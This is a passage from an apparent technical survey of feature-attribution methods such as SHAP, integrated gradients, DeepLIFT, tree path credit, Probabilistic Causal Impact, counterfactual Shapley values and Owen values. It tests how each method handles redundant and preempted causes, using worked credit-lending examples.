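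Deleting features cumulatively is better. The output starts at 1.3. Removing the debt, then the default, then the fee takes it to 1.3, 0.3 and 0. Removing the fee first, then the other two, takes it to 1, 1 and 0. The average output is lower in the first sequence, so the test now favours the explanation that ranks the two sufficient faults at the top. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels cumulatively, in steps of 10%, so this flaw affects their comparison less.

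Another approach is to keep one feature and reset all the others to the baseline.

| Feature | Remove it alone | Keep only it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt in case 1 | still refused | still refused |
| Debt in case 2 | approved | approved |
| A feature the model ignores, in either case | still refused | approved |

The removal test gives the same result for the debt in case 1 as for an ignored feature, and the keeping test gives the same result for the debt in case 2 as for an ignored feature, so we need both tests to tell all three apart.

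Statistical redundancy spoils a more elaborate test called remove and retrain. This test deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and trains a new model on what is left, because a model may behave strangely on inputs with missing pieces. In case 4, a correct explanation names the debt ratio. Once the ratio is deleted, the new model learns to use the debt grade instead and makes the same decisions as the original. The explanation therefore fails the test, although the original model never used the grade.

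Cai and colleagues repeated this test on three image datasets and, like earlier researchers, found that all the attribution methods they tried did worse than choosing pixels at random. They blame this mainly on pixels with negative scores, which survive the deletion and still carry useful information, but say redundant features also distort the results. They recommend keeping the top-ranked features instead and retraining only the network's last layer. In case 4, a model fully retrained on the grade alone would do as well as one retrained on the ratio. But if only the last layer is retrained and the frozen earlier layers don't pass the grade on, the last layer can't learn to use it, so the test would correctly favour the ratio.

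## Preemption and scores computed only from inputs and outputs

Every score worked out so far for the lender in case 1 is also the score for the staged lender in case 3. The argument that this is unavoidable, and that it's a problem, is short:

1. The two lenders make the same decision about every possible applicant.
2. A method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs gives the same scores to any two models that make the same decisions, provided the applicant and the baseline or background population are the same.
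3. The staged lender refused the applicant because of the debt and never looked at the default. The lender in case 1 counted both.
4. Scores that report which reason acted must therefore differ between the two lenders.
5. So no method that uses only inputs and outputs can report which reason acted.

You can check premise 1 by comparing the tables for the two cases. Premise 2 follows from the meaning of "only". Premise 3 is more open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about whether each fault in case 1 is a cause or only the pair is. But we can avoid that dispute by adding another staged lender, which checks the default first and opens the debt record only if the applicant passes that check.

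| Lender | Records it opens for this applicant | What produced the refusal | Shapley scores for debt and default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both at once | both | both faults | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Checks debt first | debt | debt | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Checks default first | default | default | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The scores use the faultless baseline. A method that gave the debt all the credit would be correct for the lender that checks debt first but wrong for the one that checks the default first, since those two also make identical decisions and so they would get the same scores.

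Running the model on more applicants doesn't help distinguish the three lenders, because they all give the same answers. Another kind of evidence is needed, such as the source code, a log of which records the lender opened, or a credit bureau's invoice for the default record.

### Implementation invariance

Some researchers deliberately make the design choice described in Premise 2. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give identical scores to functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs.

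Their first reason is that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, and this definition doesn't mention how the network works inside. Their second is that a network often has more adjustable parameters than it needs, so training can arrive at different settings that compute the same function. Which settings it reaches may depend on the random starting point, and it would be odd for an explanation to depend on that.

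DeepLIFT breaks the axiom, and a small example shows why this looks bad. Suppose debt severity can exceed 1, and an applicant has debt severity x1 = 2 and default severity x2 = 1. One network computes min(1, x1 + x2). Another caps the debt at 1 before adding, so it computes min(1, min(1, x1) + x2). The two networks give the same output whenever both severities are zero or more.

In the first network, the sum rises by 3 from the baseline and the output rises by 1, so DeepLIFT's Rescale rule credits each input with a third of its own change, which is 2/3 for the debt and 1/3 for the default. In the second network, the cap cuts the debt's change from 2 to 1, so the sum rises by only 2 and each input gets 1/2. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3 for both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the difference to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but not, in general, for the ratios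 of differences that DeepLIFT uses.

A refusal notice shouldn't change because a programmer added a redundant cap. But the axiom that prevents this also prevents a method from distinguishing the staged lender from the lender in case 1. Breaking the axiom isn't enough to get preemption right, either. Both of these networks use both inputs, so the change in DeepLIFT's scores doesn't reflect one reason producing the refusal while the other plays no part.

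### Identical equations with different verdicts

In 2007, Ned Hall raised a parallel problem in philosophy for theories based on structural models. Those theories can separate case 1 from case 3 by adding a variable for whether the lender opens the default record, but they have trouble with pairs of stories that people judge differently even though the equations are the same.

In a standard example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but an assassin who planned to poison it loses his nerve and never does. The man survives if there is an antidote or if there is no poison, and both are true. In another case, a window breaks if either of two rocks hits it, and both do. The equations for the two cases have the same form, and their variables have matching values. Most people would call each rock a cause of the breakage, but few would say that the antidote saved the man, since he was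 never poisoned.

In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald says that any theory of this kind has two parts, a recipe for reading causes off a model and an account of which models are suitable. The second part is pressing because of what McDonald calls the problem of structural isomorphs. The standard response is to add a normative parameter, which is information about what is normal or expected, as Halpern did for the train and the railway switch. McDonald points out that people with realist sympathies, who think causation is independent of our norms, have reason to resist this. In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hitchcock (2009) answered Hall's criticisms and presented counterexamples to Hall's alternative theory.

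In a loan version of the antidote example, a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or a clean record, and the applicant has both. If the baseline is someone with a default and no guarantor, the Shapley value gives the guarantor 1/2 of the credit for the approval. If the baseline is an ordinary applicant with a clean record and no guarantor, the lender would already approve the baseline, so there is no difference in outcome to divide and the guarantor gets 0. The baseline can therefore play part of the role that philosophers give to normality.

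It can't do the same for cases 1 and 3, because any single baseline gives both lenders the same scores. Someone could use a different baseline for each lender, but they would already have to know how each lender decides in order to choose the baselines.

### A bank that checks only men's credit

Urbaniak and colleagues imagine a lender, the Old Boys' Club Bank, that reviews applications in stages. It rejects Alice because she is a woman and never looks at her bad credit.

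In terms of inputs and outputs, the bank refuses anyone who is a woman or has bad credit, which is the rule in case 1 with different features. If the two traits are independent and each occurs in half the applicants, SHAP gives gender and credit 0.125 each, the same as debt and default. The traits aren't correlated here, and the even split follows from the rule alone. Urbaniak and colleagues, however, attribute the roughly even split of responsibility to SHAP's reliance on correlation.

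They then add chance to the bank's procedure. The bank now checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. A man who fails the check still gets the loan 5% of the time, and a woman who passes is turned down 10% of the time. This gives the following chances of approval.

| | Bad credit | Good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0% | 18% |
| Man | 4.5% | 90% |

This example compares Alice with Bob, a man who also has bad credit and was refused. Gender and credit are still independent, and half the population are women and half have bad credit. The scores below divide the difference between each person's chance of refusal and the average chance of about 72%.

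| | Gender | Credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.107 | 0.174 | 0.281 |
| Bob | −0.107 | 0.343 | 0.236 |

The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues are the same as these, because neither trait influences the other.

Urbaniak and colleagues object to two results in the table. First, Alice's credit ranks above her gender, although the bank probably never looked at her credit. Second, gender gets a score of the same size for both people, although Alice's gender kept her from being considered and Bob's only let him reach a check that he failed.

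The second objection is weaker than it looks. Alice's and Bob's gender scores have opposite signs, which shows that being a man counted in Bob's favour. They are the same size only because half of the applicants are women. If women made up 20% of applicants, Alice's gender score would be 0.171 and Bob's −0.043.

The first objection is a good one, but the explanation they give for it is wrong. They say that bad credit correlates with the credit-check mechanism, so averaging over the population inflates its score. But the calculation has only two inputs, which are independent. With two features, the gap between their Shapley values equals the gap between their contributions when each is added first. Credit outranks gender because the bank refuses 97.75% of people with bad credit and 91% of women, a gap of 0.0675, which matches the table. Both groups include women with bad credit, who never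 get a loan, so the whole gap comes from the other half of each group: the bank approves 4.5% of men with bad credit and 18% of women with good credit.

To test this, suppose loan officers overlooked 20% of men's failed checks instead of 5%. A man with bad credit would then have an 18% chance of approval, and Alice's two scores would tie. If officers overlooked more than 20%, gender would rank first. They make this concession only to men, so the bank would still treat Alice the same way. The ranking of her scores therefore depends on how the bank treats other people, which seems a more serious objection than correlation.

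Chance also strengthens the original argument, which no longer needs two lenders. Two women with identical files at the same bank can be refused for different reasons. In the calculation by Urbaniak and colleagues, 20% of women with Alice's file are checked and fail, 70% go unchecked but would have been checked if they were men, and 10% would have gone unchecked either way. They all have the same inputs and are all refused, so SHAP gives them the same scores.

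### Adding the check as an input

An obvious remedy is to give the method more information. Urbaniak and colleagues add a third input, which records whether the applicant failed a credit check. In their example, Bob failed one, but Alice didn't because she never had one.

The marginal version of SHAP is then undefined for both Alice and Bob. It fills in missing features independently, so about 14% of the combinations it uses for the average applicant have good credit and a failed check. Nobody can have both, so the bank's chance of approving such a person is undefined. A fitted model would return some number here, but nothing in the data would support it. Causal Shapley values avoid this problem for Alice but not for Bob, because they fix his failed check while drawing his credit from the whole population.

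For Alice, the causal values are 0.176 for credit, 0.097 for gender and 0.007 for the absence of a failed check. Credit still comes first, and its lead has widened slightly. This is because somebody with bad credit and no failed check can't have been checked at all, and the bank rejects unchecked men as well as unchecked women, so gender adds nothing once those two facts are given. In the held-fixed test, the absence of a failed check instead describes a man who was checked and didn't fail, and he gets the loan.

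The result therefore depends on how we define the enlarged model. In the version without chance, the bank's final step approves any man who has no failed check. If we take that step as the model and use a man with good credit and no failed check as the baseline, Alice's gender gets a score of 1 and her credit gets 0, as it should. But the same calculation attributes all of Bob's refusal to the failed check and none to the bad credit that caused him to fail it.

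The scores for the staged lender in case 3 depend just as much on which extra input we add. Suppose we add whether the default record is open, so that the model refuses anyone with high debt and anyone whose open record shows a default. The baseline applicant has low debt, no default and an open record. Our applicant has high debt, a default and a closed record. The Shapley values are 5/6 for the debt, 1/3 for the default and −1/6 for the closed record, so the debt now clearly gets the most credit. The default still gets some because in two of the six orders it is added first, while the record is still open. In one of those two orders the record is closed next, which reverses the refusal and gives the closed record its negative score.

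Adding an internal fact can therefore distinguish the two lenders, since in case 1 the record is always open and the scores stay at 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But the analyst has to know which fact to add, and even then the idle default may keep a third of the credit.

### Credit along the path of a decision tree

A decision tree is a natural way to represent a staged lender. It applies one test at a time, and each result leads either to another test or to a decision. The tree for the lender in case 3 splits on debt first. High debt leads straight to a refusal, and low debt leads to a split on the default.

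We can explain a tree's decision by following the applicant down the tree. At each split, we credit the feature used there with the change in average output from that node to the next. Lundberg and colleagues call this the Saabas method, after the person who proposed it.

With the even population, the average refusal rate at the top of the tree is 0.75. An applicant with both faults takes the high-debt branch, where the rate is 1 and the path ends, so debt gets the 0.25 increase and the default gets 0. If the tree splits on the default first, the scores are swapped. Each entry below gives the score for debt, then the score for default.

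| Applicant | Tree splits on debt first | Tree splits on default first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults | 0.25, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.125 |
| Default only | −0.25, 0.5 | 0, 0.25 | −0.125, 0.375 |

In both rows, the Shapley value is the average of the values for the two trees, because each tree corresponds to one order of entry. The asymmetric values of Frye and colleagues would also give 0.25 and 0 for the applicant with both faults if we declared that debt comes first. The order used for asymmetric values normally describes how debt and default are related in the world, while the order used for path credit is the order of the lender's questions.

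Lundberg and colleagues, who developed TreeSHAP, reject path credit as inconsistent, meaning that a feature's score can fall when the model changes to rely on it more. In their example, Model A is the fever-and-cough model from their experiment, in which the risk is 80 with both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 10 for anyone with a cough. Equal numbers of patients have each combination of symptoms. The tree for Model A splits on fever first, and the tree for Model B splits on cough first because cough now matters more.

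| Patient with both symptoms | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, path credit (fever first) | 20 | 40 |
| Model B, path credit (cough first) | 40 | 25 |
| Model A, Shapley value | 30 | 30 |
| Model B, Shapley value | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in Model B, but its path credit drops from 40 to 25. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

This objection is strong when the tree was fitted to data, because the order of the splits is then a by-product of training, and a slightly different sample could reverse it. It's much weaker for a staged process, where the steps actually happened in that order. A lender that moves its debt check from second place to first has changed its procedure, and it isn't obvious that the scores should ignore this. The inconsistency in the example also comes entirely from the change of order. If Model B kept fever as its first split, path credit would be 20 for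 fever and 45 for cough, so cough's score would rise by 5.

Path credit has another weakness that the reply doesn't address. Suppose the tree splits on debt first in case 2, where a refusal requires both faults. The average refusal rate rises from 0.25 to 0.5 with the debt and then to 1 with the default, so the debt gets 0.25 and the default gets 0.5. The default gets twice as much credit because it comes second, even though the lender opened both records and needed both. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports the same bias in larger trees of this kind, where splits near the top get much less credit than splits near the bottom. When either fault is enough, as in case 1, the bias is reversed and the first fault gets all the credit. The order of the questions therefore justifies giving zero to a record that nobody opened, but it doesn't justify how path credit divides the rest.

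Path credit gives more to later splits, but people don't seem to. In the experiment with Model A, the most common answer was to divide credit equally, and the second most common was to give more to fever, the first question in the tree. Fewer people gave more to cough, which is what path credit does.

Most tree-based credit models also add up the results of hundreds of trees. Some trees may not use the default at all, while in others it decides the output, and *Explainable AI for Trees* notes that simply reporting the path is unhelpful in such models. We could still add up the path credit from every tree, but the total would no longer show whether the model ignored a particular record.

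### Whether it matters which reason acted

Defenders of input-output methods can accept this argument and still say that their goal is to explain the function. That is reasonable for many purposes. A regulator who wants to know how a lender will treat the next thousand applicants needs to know only which ones it will refuse. The same is true of a competitor who wants to copy the model or an engineer deciding whether to replace it.

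The position is also attractive because the alternative can lead to silly distinctions. Consider two small networks, each of which computes the more severe of two faults:

- x1 + max(0, x2 − x1)
- x2 + max(0, x1 − x2)

The two networks give the same output for every input. For an applicant with both faults at 1, the "max" term is zero in each. If we hold that term at zero in the first network, removing the debt drops the output to 0, while removing the default has no effect. By the held-fixed test, the debt caused the refusal in the first network, but in the second, the default did. Training could have produced either network, and it's hard to believe that the applicant is owed a different explanation depending on which one it produced. Sundararajan and colleagues seem right about cases like this.

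Scores computed only from inputs and outputs seem wrong about a lender that never orders the default record, because ordering it matters outside the calculation. It determines whether the lender pays for the record and whether an error in it could affect the result. US rules on refusal notices also distinguish between a lender that orders the record and one that doesn't. The intermediate step seems to matter when people have some reason to care about the step itself. A line of code that skips its second condition to save a few nanoseconds falls somewhere in between, though probably closer to the two networks.

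Another reply is that real preemption is rare in software because many models evaluate all their inputs at once. A scorecard adds up every deduction, and a logistic regression multiplies every feature by its weight. Neither skips an input, so equal scores for debt and default are correct. Dyrkolbotn's principle of presumption supports this, because an ordinary scorecard contains no independent evidence that anything blocked the effect of either fault.

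This reply works for scorecards but not for every case. The two networks above also read all their inputs at once, and the held-fixed test still finds an idle cause in each. Lending decisions also often pass through several stages, such as an identity check, fixed rules, a fitted model and, for some cases, a human reviewer. Even if the fitted model weighs everything together, an applicant who fails the fixed rules may never reach it. Someone who explains only the model will then give reasons for a decision the model didn't make.

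The third reply is that a preempted reason, such as the default that the staged lender never read, still matters to an applicant who wants to reapply. An applicant given scores of 1 and 0 would fix only one fault, whereas scores of 1/2 and 1/2 at least show both.

That is a good reason to tell applicants about the default, but not to call it a cause of the refusal. Alice's case shows how mixing the two can mislead applicants. If the bank reports 0.174 for credit and 0.107 for gender, it can truthfully say that credit was the larger factor according to a standard method. Alice might then spend a year improving her credit, which would raise her chance of approval from 0 to only 18%, or not at all in the version without chance. Both she and the applicant with the unread default would be better served if the bank listed what would have to change separately from what caused the refusal.

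### Policy overrides

Some lenders compute a full credit score and then apply a policy that can overrule it. Suppose an applicant's score is too low for approval and the policy also requires refusal. Nothing interrupted the scoring, so this case resembles trumping, with the policy in the role of the major and the score in the role of the sergeant.

Input-output methods can do better here than with the staged lender if the policy sometimes forces an approval. Suppose a third of applicants have an override to refuse, a third have an override to approve and a third have none, and half of each group have failing scores. The lender then refuses half of all applicants. The probability that our applicant is refused rises from 1/2 to 1 if we learn only that they have an override to refuse, and to 2/3 if we learn only that their score is a fail. The Shapley values are 5/12 for the override and 1/12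 for the score. The override gets most of the credit because switching it to approve would have changed the decision, while changing the score wouldn't have. This is close to Lewis's idea of influence.

The advantage disappears if the policy can only refuse people, as with a fraud blocklist. The lender then refuses anyone who is on the list or has a failing score. This is the same rule as in case 1, so against a baseline with neither problem, the list and the score each get 1/2 of the credit.

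## Methods that trace the active route or credit features as a group

A method needs information about the steps between the application and the decision to tell the staged lender in case 3 from the lender in case 1. Urbaniak and colleagues, who devised the example of the bank that checks only men's credit, propose a score called Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI) that uses this information. They compute it by running the held-fixed test many times with different facts held fixed and averaging the results.

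### Probabilistic Causal Impact step by step

The analyst starts with a causal model of the whole decision process, including its random steps. They then list the candidate causes and the intermediate facts that the test may hold fixed. For Alice, the woman with bad credit whom the bank refused, the candidates are gender and credit, and the only intermediate fact is whether she failed a credit check. Each run has five steps:

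1. Draw the chance events, such as whether the bank would check this applicant.
2. Pick a set of candidates. For Alice this is gender, credit or both, with equal probability.
3. Pick which intermediate facts to hold at their actual values. For Alice there is an even chance of holding the result of the check and of holding nothing.
4. Run the model twice with the same chance events, once with the chosen candidates at their actual values (sufficiency) and once with them changed (necessity).
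5. Score 1 if the first run gives the actual outcome and the second doesn't. Otherwise score 0.

A candidate's PCI score is its average over all runs, counting any run that left it out as 0. If the outcome is a quantity, such as a price, step 5 instead measures how much further the second run's outcome is from the actual outcome than the first run's.

In 70% of draws, the bank doesn't check Alice but would if she were a man. The table shows her chance of approval in those draws.

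| Traits changed | Nothing held fixed | "No failed check" held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5% | 100% |
| Credit | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The most important case is the top right cell, where a man with bad credit gets the loan. He would normally fail the check, but we hold fixed that Alice didn't fail one. The following scores average over the other draws as well, and Bob is the man with bad credit who failed his check.

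| | With the held-fixed step | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's gender | 0.263 | 0.210 |
| Alice's credit | 0.199 | 0.240 |
| Bob's gender | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Bob's credit | 0.119 | 0.228 |

Without the held-fixed step, Alice's credit outranks her gender, as it does under SHAP. With it, her gender comes first.

These published figures contain a small error that doesn't affect the ranking. Each trait appears in two thirds of the draws, and the calculation multiplies by that share twice. The paper's definition uses the same draw for both runs, so the share should be counted only once, which would give Alice 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit.

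### Credit for traits that did nothing

It is less clear that Alice's credit deserves a score so close to her gender's. Urbaniak and colleagues want it to be above zero because the bank checks 20% of women, so her bad credit may have been why it rejected her. But about nine tenths of the credit score comes from draws that change both traits together, and in many of those, changing her gender alone would have been enough. Even if we knew from the bank's log that nobody had checked Alice, her credit would still score 0.194, barely less than before.

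Step 2 causes this because it credits every member of a set that passes the test, including any that contributed nothing. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant based only on debt, and an analyst lists the applicant's shoe size as a second candidate. Changing debt alone reverses the refusal, and so does changing debt and shoe size together. The definition therefore gives debt a score of 2/3 and shoe size a score of 1/3.

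The same thing happens to the staged lender when we take "the lender opened the default record" as the intermediate fact and hold it fixed half the time. Each entry below gives the scores for debt and default, in that order, calculated from the definition.

| Lender | Sets of any size | One candidate at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: either fault is enough | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0 |
| Case 2: it takes both faults | 2/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
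| Case 3: checks debt first | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/4, 0 |

PCI gives all three lenders different scores, which the Shapley value can't do. However, it gives the unread default in case 3 a score of 1/3, the same as a default that the lender in case 1 counted. Changing one candidate at a time reduces the unread default's score to zero, but it also gives both faults in case 1 a score of zero, as the but-for test does.

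Filtering out sets with superfluous members avoids this problem. Halpern's 2015 version of the held-fixed test requires a cause to contain nothing superfluous, and Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the filter gives the same verdicts as that test. With the filter, the default in case 3 would score 0 and each fault in case 1 would keep its 1/3. Alice's published scores don't use this filter.

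### How well PCI does in tests

The seven criteria for Alice and Bob come from the same paper as the method. Four require the gender and credit scores of both applicants to be above zero. The other three require Alice's gender to outrank her credit, Bob's credit to outrank his gender, and gender to count for more in Alice's case than in Bob's. PCI meets all seven, but SHAP doesn't rank Alice's gender above her credit or give gender a higher score for Alice than for Bob.

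None of the seven compares the two applicants' credit. Bob's bad credit led directly to his failed check but scores 0.119, while Alice's, which the bank probably never looked at, scores 0.199. A reader who compared the two reports would wrongly conclude that Alice's credit mattered more. Bob's score is lower partly because holding his failed check fixed blocks the route by which his credit had its effect.

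In a second example, a signal passes from X through M to Y, with noise added at each step. When all three are equally far above average, SHAP credits X and M with 0.25 each for the value of Y. PCI gives them 0.249 and 0.283 with nothing held fixed, and 0.186 and 0.319 when it can hold the third variable fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues count PCI's ranking of M, the direct cause, above X as a success, but they concede that ranking the direct cause first is a convention and that a method that ranked X first would be equally principled.

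When all three variables are exactly average, SHAP gives each a score of zero, because the prediction equals the average and there is no difference to divide. PCI still gives both causes positive scores. This helps a borderline applicant whose predicted risk matches the population average but who wants to know what produced it.

The main check against established verdicts uses an artificial model that contains an ordinary cause, an overdetermined outcome, a preempted cause and an irrelevant variable. PCI passed all ten comparisons. It ranked active causes above preempted ones and scored the irrelevant variable near zero. A gap between scores only had to exceed the sampling noise, about 0.15, so the comparisons test the order of the scores more than their size.

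PCI is also much faster than an exact search for causes, which has to try every combination of candidates and held facts. On a family of enlarged rock-throwing problems, with an hour of computing time for each, exact search reached about 17 variables, while a version of PCI that tests only necessity reached between 73 and 145, depending on the settings. This version named the right causes more than 85% of the time on problems with up to about 60 variables according to one statement in the paper, or up to 89 variables according to another.

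Sampling works unusually well on these problems. If holding one set of facts fixed reveals a cause, holding a larger set that contains it does too, so many sets reveal the same cause. In a model where only one rare combination reveals the cause, sampling could miss it or take as long as exact search.

Two further applications have no agreed right answer. One is a simulated epidemic, where the but-for test couldn't separate the effects of a lockdown and of masks on whether infections peaked above a limit. PCI gave the lockdown about twice the score it gave masks and ranked it first in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics.

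The other application is a commercially used property-valuation model with components trained on millions of data points. PCI spread credit across the model's internal variables, while SHAP gave almost all of it to a few variables near the end of the calculation. The variable names are secret under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't judge which result is more sensible. Urbaniak and colleagues say the application shows that PCI is feasible on a real system but doesn't confirm that it is correct.

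### What the analyst has to supply

A lender's own staff can usually write down a causal model of its decision process, because they designed the process. An outside auditor has to infer the steps from data, and many processes can produce the same data, as the staged lender and the lender in case 1 do. If the auditor's model has the wrong steps, PCI will trace a route that the decision never took.

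The analyst also chooses the candidates, the facts to hold fixed, the replacement values and how often to draw each set. These choices affect the scores, as the difference between the two columns for case 3 shows. Comparing two candidates' scores is fair only if the draws include both equally often. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend checking whether the ranking changes with the size of the sets, and argue that SHAP makes similar choices without declaring them. That is true, but a lender free to choose the weights could still pick those that give the most convenient ranking.

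### Counterfactual Shapley values

*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the Shapley average with a different measure of a set's effect. The method starts with a person as they actually are, replaces some of their features with those of another randomly chosen person, and updates everything that depends on those features. The effect of a set of features is the actual outcome minus the average outcome after this replacement. A feature's score is the amount it adds to the effect of a set, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added.

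The calculation uses only situations that fit everything known about the case, including the outcome. Suppose 90% of people get flu only if they are unvaccinated, 1% get it either way and 9% never get it, and one person in ten is vaccinated. A vaccinated person who gets flu must belong to the 1%, for whom the vaccine made no difference, so the vaccine's counterfactual score is zero. An ordinary Shapley value gives the vaccine −0.81, which reflects its effect on all the people it protects rather than on this patient.

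Lee and colleagues judge attribution methods by three requirements:

- Causal admissibility: a feature must get zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome, whatever the other features were, in any situation that fits the known facts.
- Causal explanatory power: a feature must get a non-zero score whenever some admissible method would give it one.
- Causal normality: if a feature pushes towards the outcome, its score must rise as its value becomes more unusual.

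They prove that their scores meet the first and third requirements, and the second except in rare cases where positive and negative effects cancel exactly. For those cases, they suggest reporting the variance of a feature's contributions alongside the average.

Their first image experiment uses handwritten digits whose colour is a strong clue to the digit, except that zeros are always white. One classifier uses the colour images, and another converts every image to grey first. Conditional Shapley values were identical for the two classifiers. Interventional values correctly gave colour no credit in the grey classifier, but they gave it credit when the colour classifier classified white zeros, where changing the hue has no effect. The counterfactual version gave colour a value of 0 for the grey classifier and a range that included 0 for white zeros in the colour classifier.

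The second experiment uses photographs of celebrities and two classifiers that judge whether a person's mouth is open. Smiling people often have open mouths, so Lee and colleagues trained one classifier on data reweighted to remove that link. For a photograph of a man smiling with his mouth closed, the other two kinds of Shapley value credited the smile under both classifiers. The counterfactual score for the smile was indistinguishable from zero under the reweighted classifier and positive under the ordinary one, as they expected. They found a similar difference in a larger sample of 20 images for each combination of smile and mouth.

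In both experiments they built the causal model themselves, so they knew what the answer should be. Without such a model, the scores can be impossible to calculate. Lee and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no variables, nothing can be learned about a counterfactual score from observational data alone. For example, a trader who bets on whether a price will rise or fall may win exactly half the time with either bet. The data would look the same if the bet had no effect on the result, even though switching the trader's bet would have turned a win into a loss or a loss into a win. A causal diagram sometimes makes it possible to calculate a range for the score.

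### The two lenders get the same scores again

Lee and colleagues illustrate redundant causes with grass that is wet from both rain and a sprinkler. Changing either one leaves the grass wet, so they look at changes to both together. Case 1 has the same structure. With the even population, replacing only the applicant's debt or only the default never reverses the refusal. Replacing both reverses it a quarter of the time, when the other person has neither fault. Each fault therefore scores 0.125, the same as under SHAP.

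In case 3, replacing a high debt with a low one makes the lender open the default record, find the default and refuse anyway. As before, replacing both faults reverses a quarter of refusals, so each fault scores 0.125. The method uses counterfactuals, but it lets every consequence of a replacement follow and never keeps the record closed.

Adding the record as a third candidate doesn't help either. If the method replaces both the debt and the record, it takes both values from the same other person. Everyone with low debt has an open record, so the method never combines low debt with a closed record, the combination that would single out the debt. The record scores 0 and the two faults keep their scores of 0.125.

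Alice's scores don't improve either. The bank refuses every woman with bad credit, so knowing that it refused Alice adds no information, and her counterfactual scores equal her SHAP scores.

Lee and colleagues describe two companies that hire anyone who has a manager's referral or passes an interview, but the first company passes only referred candidates at the interview. They argue that a successful candidate with both owes the job only to the referral at the first company, and to both at the second. Their measure separates the two companies, but so does the but-for test, because without any referrals the candidate would lose the job at the first company and keep it at the second. The two lenders are harder to separate because no change to the application makes them behave differently.

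### Scoring several features as one unit

Dividing credit among redundant features is awkward, but a method can avoid it by treating them as one unit. The group Shapley value adds all the members of a group at once, so each group counts as a single player. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, also gives scores to the individual members. It averages each member's contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group enter consecutively, and the members' scores add up to the group's score.

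In the earlier example, the lender's file recorded low income in three columns, and debt could rank first because those columns split the credit for income. When the columns are credited as a group, income gets all 6 points.

| | Income, as one group | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Weights 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 4 |

Marginal and conditional filling give the same result, because the three columns always change together and no impossible applicants arise. A fourth copy wouldn't dilute the score. Dividing the 6 points within the group would make the two ways of filling give different results again. For a refusal notice, it is probably better to report only the group's score.

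In this example, adding the three separate scores would also give 6, because the model is a simple sum. In a model with a threshold, the sum of the separate scores can differ from the group's score. Suppose the lender in case 1 records the default in two columns and refuses anyone with high debt or a mark in either column. Against the faultless baseline, the Shapley value gives each of the three columns 1/3, so the default's total is 2/3 and it outranks the debt only because the lender recorded it twice. If the two default columns are treated as one group, the debt and the default get 1/2 each.

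Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) argue in *Why Groups Matter* that credit-scoring models need related features to be scored as a group. In one of their examples, a lender can record late payments as either of two pairs of counts: those under and those over three months late, or the total and those over three months late. Both pairs contain the same information, but for an applicant whose late payments are all over three months late, the Shapley scores of the two counts add up to about 1/2 with the first pair and 2/3 with the second. Scoring the two counts as a group gives the same result for either pair.

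Integrated gradients passes this test but fails a similar one in which a company's retained earnings are replaced with the ratio of earnings to assets. The combined score for the two features falls from 0.58 to 0.49, although the model's prediction stays the same.

Adding up separate scores can give a worse payment record a lower total. In another example from Chen, Chen and Ye, two measures of late payment raise the risk and a third feature lowers it. Doubling one of the late-payment measures reduces their combined Shapley score from 1.33 to 1.16. The group score stays at 1.00 because the applicant's predicted risk is already close to its maximum.

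Chen, Chen and Ye also tried the methods on a public credit-scoring dataset, using one applicant with nine late payments and a card balance just over the limit. The card balance ranked first when features were scored separately, but late payments ranked first when features were scored in groups. The researchers then changed one of the late payments to be a month later. This lowered the combined score for late payments under the ordinary Shapley value and integrated gradients, but not under the Owen value. The example is useful, but it covers only one applicant, and the standards for judging the methods are the researchers' own.

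### Who chooses the groups

Chen, Chen and Ye suggest grouping features that describe the same characteristic in the same unit, features that appear together in a ratio, and features where one is always a more serious version of another. These rules are sensible for three counts of late payments, but they are harder to apply to debt and default. Debt and default are different facts about a person, though they are often correlated and a lender could plausibly file both under "credit history".

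A method that scored the two faults as a group would give the group a score of 1 in cases 1, 2 and 3. That agrees with the collectivist view of case 1, and with people's willingness to judge a pair as a cause in its own right. But the applicant couldn't tell from this score whether to repair one fault or both, or whether the lender read the default record at all.

Scoring features as a group can also hide effects that cancel. In their test, Chen, Chen and Ye grouped monthly income with the ratio of debt payments to income. If a borrower's heavy debts added 3 points of risk and a high income removed 3, the group would score zero, and the borrower would see "income information" listed as irrelevant.

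How the features are grouped also affects their ranking. A lender that would rather not cite low income could leave the three income columns separate so that debt ranks first, while one that wanted to cite income could group them. Both reports would be arithmetically correct. Fixing the groups before seeing any applicant's scores, and publishing them, would make the choice harder to abuse, but it wouldn't settle which groups are right.

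### Describing the structure in words

A lender could also explain how the reasons combined. With two faults, it only has to run the model on the four combinations and describe the result.

| Lender | Shapley scores | What the lender could write |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | "Your debt and your recent default would each have led to refusal alone. You would need to resolve both." |
| Case 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | "We refused you because you have both high debt and a recent default. Resolving either would be enough." |
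| Case 3 | 1/2, 1/2 | "We refused you because of your debt. We did not check for defaults, but we will if your debt falls, and a recent default would then lead to refusal." |

An applicant who sees two equal scores might reasonably guess that each fault accounts for half of the refusal, and that repairing one would get them halfway to a loan. The sentences prevent that guess, which is wrong for both the first and the second lender. The third notice also gives the cause of the refusal separately from the repairs.

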